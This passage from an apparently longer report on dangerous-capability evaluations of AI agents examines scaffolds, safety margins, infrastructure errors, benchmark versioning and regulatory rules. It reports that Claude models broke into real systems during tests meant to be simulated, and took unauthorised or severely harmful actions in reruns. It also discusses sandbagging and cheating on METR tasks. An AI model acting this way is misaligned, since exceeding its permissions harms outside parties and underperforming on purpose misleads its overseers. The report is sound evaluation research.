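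An open internet connection can raise a model's capability score if the model finds useful tools or published answers online. It can also lower the score if the model spends hours on a real system that has nothing to do with the task. A model that never finds the secret text that counts as a solution scores zero, even if it has broken into a real company's systems. In that case, the transcript would be much better evidence of dangerous capability than the score.

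#### How much the mistake explains

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. In September, it revised this view. It still believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, but now thinks the models too readily dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

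The evidence for the revised view comes partly from reruns in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the information they saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same misleading description can therefore affect one model more than another.

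Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently in a real one.

Evaluators sometimes give agents internet access on purpose. AISI did so in a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

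### Whether safety margins cover these errors

Evaluators know their measurements are imperfect, so some leave a wide margin below the danger level. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR extrapolated from past trends and estimated that OpenAI's models would have a horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026. It treated 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and judged that even this was below the level needed for the catastrophic risks it was considering.

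METR then checked how much various faults could change its estimate:

| Version of the estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min |

METR concluded that none of these changes would affect its assessment. It also argued that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, so benchmark scores are more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

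This argument is fairly strong for the faulty tasks. If the forecast rose by the same 28%, it would be about 17 hours, still under METR's upper limit of 20. If the model also got credit for attempts that METR considered clear cheating, the forecast would be about 26 hours. That would exceed the limit, but since METR thought 20 hours was still safe, it would not by itself mean that the model was dangerous.

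The margin was convincing in this case because METR had measured the errors that the margin was meant to cover. In the missing-tool example, suppose the safety team lowers its threshold for action from 50% to 40%. It now catches the stronger model, which scored 45%. But if the missing tool had affected 15 tasks instead of 10, that model would have scored 37.5% and been missed. The lower threshold also flags the weaker model, whose true score is 40%, so a wider margin causes more false alarms.

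Some measured errors are too large for an ordinary safety margin to cover. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An evaluator with a 30% threshold would have to act at 5% to catch that model with the smaller budget. AISI measured a sevenfold difference in time horizon between two token limits, but quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 made almost no difference in METR's test. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a margin based on one kind of test is wide enough for another.

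A margin based on last year's models may also be too small for this year's, since AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets. The assumption that real situations are harder than tests needs updating too, since Claude models have now broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated.

Evidence from other tests can make up for a poor measurement, as it did in METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol. This works best when the other tests have different weaknesses, because tests that share a scaffold, token limit or leaky environment can all be wrong in the same direction. A long-term trend is unaffected by faults in any one new test, but it is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. The corrections METR tried for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed its time horizon by less than a factor of two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the treatment of cheating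 alone changed it by a factor of more than 20.

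## What standardised dangerous-capability evaluations would need

Evaluators can use a narrower safety margin when they know how much their test environment could have shifted the score. A standard evaluation setup would help them work this out, but its designers first have to decide whether to use the same scaffold for every model or the best scaffold for each.

### Comparing models and finding their limits

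Using the same scaffold for every model removes a confounder, so their scores can be compared. But thresholds usually concern the most a model can do, and using the best scaffold for each model gives a better estimate of that.

Suppose a team treats a score of 50% as dangerous and gets these results:

| | Fixed scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 35% | 40% |
| This year's model | 45% | 60% |

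With only the fixed scaffold, the team would wrongly conclude that this year's model is below the threshold. With only the best scaffolds, it would see a 20-point rise without knowing the cause. The fixed scaffold shows that the new model is 10 points better with no change in engineering. The other 10 points could come from the new model making better use of elaborate scaffolds, or from the team getting better at building them. Running last year's model with the newest scaffold would help distinguish these explanations. If the old model now scored 52%, a model already on the market would have crossed the threshold without changing.

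The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, makes a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that grading should always be the same for every model, but whether prompts and settings must be identical depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

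A model's score with the best scaffold found so far is not necessarily its maximum, because someone may later find a better scaffold. The score also depends on how much effort engineers put into the scaffold. If they spend ten weeks improving the scaffold for one model and one week on another, the second model will look safer than it is. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to document what they changed in each round of improvement, why, and how it affected the results.

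Trying many scaffolds on the test itself can also inflate the score. If four scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of the four will be about 4 points too high on average. METR avoids this by choosing its scaffold using separate practice tasks. If a single success is enough to cause concern, the correction is unnecessary and a verified success with any scaffold should count, since an attacker can try them all too.

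### Recording and checking the setup

To repeat either kind of test, evaluators need to know exactly which container image the agent used. The record should give the image's digest, or content hash, because a label such as "latest" can later refer to different files. *harbor-hf*, a tool for running benchmarks on Hugging Face's machines, accepts only runs that specify exact versions of the code, model and benchmark, as well as digests for the images and tasks.

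The digest does not describe the machine that runs the image, so the record should also include the host's processor type, operating-system version and network rules. It should list each task's guaranteed memory and kill threshold separately, as Anthropic recommends.

The right memory threshold depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic wants it low enough that agents cannot raise their scores just by using much more memory. This is sensible for a leaderboard, where everyone should face the same constraints. But an attacker can rent a larger machine, so a test of maximum capability should allow as much memory as a realistic attacker could afford.

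#### Checks on every host

Some faults appear only on particular machines. In Ding and colleagues' reruns, the same seven patches always passed on one computer and always failed on another. Evaluators therefore need to run every reference solution on every host they use. A few passes don't show that a verifier is reliable. If it wrongly rejects a correct solution 5% of the time, there is still a 60% chance that ten checks will all pass.

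Submitting the untouched starting files, which should fail, helps catch a verifier that accepts incorrect solutions. For hazardous tasks, evaluators should also try to connect to an outside address from inside the container. This check would probably have exposed the open internet connection in the tests where Anthropic's models broke into real systems.

#### Infrastructure errors

A separate count of infrastructure errors lets evaluators calculate how much those errors could have changed the score:

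lowest possible score = s/n

highest possible score = (s + f)/n

Here s is the number of successful attempts, f is the number of infrastructure errors and n is the total number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 18 of 40 attempts and infrastructure errors end four others, its score is between 45% and 55%. If the threshold is 50%, the safety team has to rerun those four attempts to decide whether the model reaches it. Anthropic found that most crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so the true score may be near the lower end, but the team should not assume this.

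Such errors can be common. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models that members of the International Network jointly ran. On InterCode, a set of 79 hacking challenges, a keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task required a file from the internet that the agents could not download, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. In another, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

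These percentages do not show how many failures the environment caused, because an agent can encounter a timeout and then fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around many of the problems. They still recommend checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of the environment.

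#### Repeated attempts

In the same exercise, the uncertainty in the average success rate stopped falling noticeably after five attempts per task. But five attempts are too few when even a single success matters. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, evaluators need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, shows how maintainers can apply some of these requirements. Its maintainers set the new limits by running the tasks with far more resources than agents should need, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit.

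According to Terminal-Bench, leading models now rarely or never run out of time, so the speed of a company's servers should have much less effect on their scores. However, limits that are generous for most models can still constrain others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the time limit or the maximum reply length in its leaderboard run, where it used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A setting that allows longer replies might have helped, but the maintainers had not turned it on.

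The maintainers also fixed the instructions, environments or verifiers of 19 tasks and removed eight others. They removed two because every current model solved them in all five attempts, two because models refused to do them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Removing tasks that every model solves helps a leaderboard separate models, but it complicates a safety threshold. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the maintainers remove ten that every model solves, its score falls from 50% to 44% although its ability has not changed, so the threshold would have to change too. Removing tasks because models refuse them would be a worse mistake in a dangerous-capability evaluation, since models are especially likely to refuse hazardous tasks and attackers may find ways around the refusals. Evaluators should keep those tasks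 and test a version of the model that does not refuse.

#### Version numbers

Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers that tell evaluators what to do with old results:

| Number that increases | Typical changes | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Tasks, prompts, tools or the agent's resource limits | Run the agents again |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The verifier | Regrade the saved work |
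| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, flaky reference solutions or unpinned dependencies | Keep the results |

The system gives readers a simple way to tell which scores are comparable. It works only if evaluators save what they need for regrading. If a task's verifier inspects a running program, they might have to save the whole state of the container.

The rule about dependencies also has a weakness, because pinning a package leaves old results valid only if the agents used the version that the maintainers pin. If the package changed several months before the maintainers pinned it, some of the old results come from a different environment, and keeping them would mix results from two environments. Evaluators can check for this if they recorded the installed versions at the time.

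### Disclosure and fixed scaffolds

Many benchmark papers do not give enough detail for readers to compare setups. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests without agents. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of five kinds of information. These are the averages:

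| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave a digest for its container image, so none received full marks for the scaffold and environment. This is probably the most certain result, because checking for a digest requires little judgement. The averages are less certain because one person scored all 12 papers, only once, and had to rely on the abstract and the project's online instructions for two of them. The original SWE-bench paper scored zero for the scaffold partly because it tested models without one.

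Agent papers have a low overall average of 0.38, mainly because of missing costs and failure counts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say the scaffold category lowers this average, but the papers scored 0.44 in that category, so leaving it out would reduce the average to 0.36.

An experiment can be careful and its result correct even if its setup is poorly disclosed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend software that records the setup automatically. They wrote about 30 lines of extra code for each of two scaffolds to save the settings, costs and failure counts after every run.

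#### The case against undisclosed scaffolds

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless readers know which scaffold each model used. They propose a standard record covering seven areas, including tools, permissions, memory handling, retries and checks on the agent's work.

There are two acceptable ways to compare models. An evaluator can use one disclosed scaffold for every model, which gives a clear ranking but only for that scaffold. Or the evaluator can test every model with every scaffold and report how much the model and the scaffold each affect the scores. The second design needs at least two models and two scaffolds.

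Zhang and colleagues tried a larger version, with three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the conversation and retried failed commands, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs:

| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
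|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds averaged 18.5 squared percentage points, compared with 2.4 between models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold can matter more than the model. But they deliberately chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, which makes the variance between models small.

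Chance also explains part of the pattern. If runs vary as much as they did in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, chance alone would produce a variance of about 3.75 in each comparison. The variance between scaffolds is much larger than that, so the better scaffolds almost certainly helped. The variance between models is smaller, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that the models differ.

Zhang and colleagues also cite six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of nine possible comparisons, as evidence that different scaffolds suit different models. Six is the most this design can produce, but three equally good models would produce that many by chance about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues' 38-point shift between Claude and GPT, described earlier, is much stronger evidence of an interaction between scaffold and model.

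Disclosure would be needed even without these reversals, because readers must know the scaffolds to judge any comparison. But disclosure does not correct the comparison. A reader who knows that one score comes from Claude Code and another from Codex still can't tell how much, if at all, the scaffolds affected the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also choose scaffolds that favour their own models. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer could have the opposite incentive and choose a weak scaffold to keep the score below the threshold. This would be harder to hide if an outside evaluator tested the models with a common scaffold.

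### What official rules require

Among official texts, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the overview, the European Commission can start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

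The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It requires signatories to:

- make evaluations accurate, relevant to real conditions and reproducible;
- match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are considering, and the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use;
- provide enough computing power for reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores;
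- allow for insufficient elicitation when they set a safety margin;
- tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored the tests and how they elicited the model's abilities.

The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It gives examples of ways to show that a result is accurate: disclosing the environment's settings, controlling for confounders and rerunning tests in different environments. The appendix on evaluations does not prescribe image digests, memory limits or a number of attempts, so two companies could both comply and still publish scores that are not comparable.

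One of the Code's exemptions depends on such a comparison. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that has already met certain conditions. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A more capable model could appear to qualify if the developer tested it with less memory or a less suitable scaffold. The Code tells developers to allow for measurement errors, but using the same setup for both models would remove many of them. The Code therefore needs fixed setups for this exemption and strong elicitation for its risk thresholds.

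#### American and international guidance

In the United States, guidance on these tests is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 from NIST, the government's standards agency, which includes CAISI. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results for both language models and agents, and NIST asked for comments until the end of March. Separate US standards for AI companies' internal controls are due in January 2027. They could make some of these practices a condition of good management, but only if they cover evaluation setups.

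The International Network published its own guide in July 2026 to complement NIST's draft. The guide does not cover agent evaluations, the tests that depend most on the environment, because they raise further questions about scaffolds and isolated environments. The Network says that many of the guide's practices still apply to them.

The Network's joint agent tests go further in practice. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Network published the results in July 2025 and that the AI Office ran the hacking tests with two other members, the UK's AISI and Australia. The three started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash and Python, then changed one setting at a time.

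Most changes had little effect. Seah and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed the prompt or removed one tool, and doubling the token limit barely raised success rates. Without the Python tool, agents ran Python through Bash, although they used many times more tokens on InterCode. A higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

This is useful evidence that small differences in setup do not always matter, but it covers only two open models and a few variations, and the intervals were wide. On Cybench, the harder of the two benchmarks, both models solved about 10% of tasks or fewer, so a worse setup could not have lowered their scores much.

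### Overfitting and shared faults

A fixed standard could encourage developers to tune their models to one setup, raising scores without a similar improvement elsewhere. For dangerous capabilities, the greater concern is that a model could recognise the standard test environment and deliberately do badly in it, which researchers call sandbagging. A public environment that never changes would probably be easy to recognise. The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of sandbagging.

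Evaluators can reduce both problems by keeping a fixed core setup for comparisons and adding versions that developers have not seen, with different file names, tools, package versions or scaffolds. Reference solutions would have to pass in every version. A large difference in scores between familiar and unfamiliar versions would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove overfitting or sandbagging, because a model may work better with some tools than others.

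Hiding test data from developers prevents a model from memorising the answers in training, but it does not prevent tuning to a familiar scaffold. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on such hidden data. The programme starts with models that process images and text, in fields such as genomics, so it does not test agents.

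A shared setup can also pass its faults on to everyone who uses it. If ten institutes use the same image and it lacks a needed tool, they will all get the same low score and may treat their agreement as confirmation. This is Brennan's "problem of one" on a larger scale. The joint exercise was open to this problem because its participants used the same implementation of Cybench, written by CAISI.

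The exercise partly solved this by sharing a baseline and giving each institute a different variation. It would be a stronger check if one institute built its own environment from a written description of the task. If its results differed from the others', the institutes would have to find out why. That takes time, but it could reveal a fault that repeated runs with the shared image would not expose.

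### Cost and obsolescence

Testing every combination of scaffold and environment is expensive. With 40 tasks, ten attempts per task, three scaffolds and two environments, an evaluator needs to run 2,400 attempts. At the $10 average that AISI reported for its long hacking runs, this would cost about $24,000 for one model. A large AI company could easily afford that, but many universities could not afford to test several models a year.

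A smaller design keeps most of the benefit. The evaluator could run all 40 tasks ten times with the fixed scaffold and ten times with the best one, then test two other variations on ten tasks each, again ten times per task. That takes 1,000 attempts and costs about $10,000. The small samples for the two variations would miss modest effects but could still reveal a serious fault.

These figures do not include the search for the best scaffold or the time people spend repairing tasks and reading transcripts. One advantage of a standard is that evaluators can share the cost of building and checking environments. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice. A cheap first test could be enough for a decision about a threshold if the model scores far below the threshold and the evaluator knows how large the test's errors are likely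 to be.

Standards can also become outdated quickly. In the joint exercise, the two models gained almost nothing from more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that newer models were still improving at 50 million. If a standard had set the token limit at 2.5 million in 2025, tests that followed it would now seriously underestimate what models can do.

A standard can avoid this by prescribing a method for choosing the token limit rather than a fixed number. Seah and colleagues recommend testing a comparable model at several limits before the main evaluation, then choosing a limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop raising scores. Evaluators would repeat this for each new generation of models. If scores are still rising at the highest limit they can test, they should report that the result may be too low.

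Changing the limits makes new scores incomparable with old ones, so evaluators also need to run some of the same models under both the old and new limits, as METR did with its old and new evaluation harnesses.

### Keeping hazardous tasks secret

For some of the most important evaluations, evaluators cannot publish every task and container image. A test of biological or hacking skills may contain information that would help an attacker, and a published solution could enter the next model's training data.

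As a compromise, the task's designers can build a sealed image, check the reference solution and publish only the image's digest. An outside evaluator then runs the image on isolated machines and publishes the score, resource limits, number of attempts and infrastructure errors. A regulator with access to the image can later recompute the digest to confirm that it is the image named in the report, without making the task public. Similarly, the Code suggests that companies show reproducibility by securely releasing test data, code and environment details to the AI Office.

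The digest cannot show that the task is sound. Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice mistakes of the kind Nicholas Carlini found in CORE-Bench's grading. At least one qualified team that did not design the test should therefore inspect the tasks and a sample of transcripts. The team could publish the number and types of faults it found without describing the hazardous content.

Anthropic points out that developers can dedicate hardware to their own tests, while outside evaluators usually have to share the model service with other users. Running the test at different hours and on different days would average out some of the variation in response times, and recording those times would help show how much remains.

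The model service can also expose the tasks in a sealed image. If the model runs on its developer's servers, those servers receive the task instructions and every file the agent reads. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing material from outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but the evaluators may be unable to verify that a company has complied. Running the model on machines the evaluator controls would keep the tasks private, but the developer would then have to trust the evaluator to protect the model from theft.
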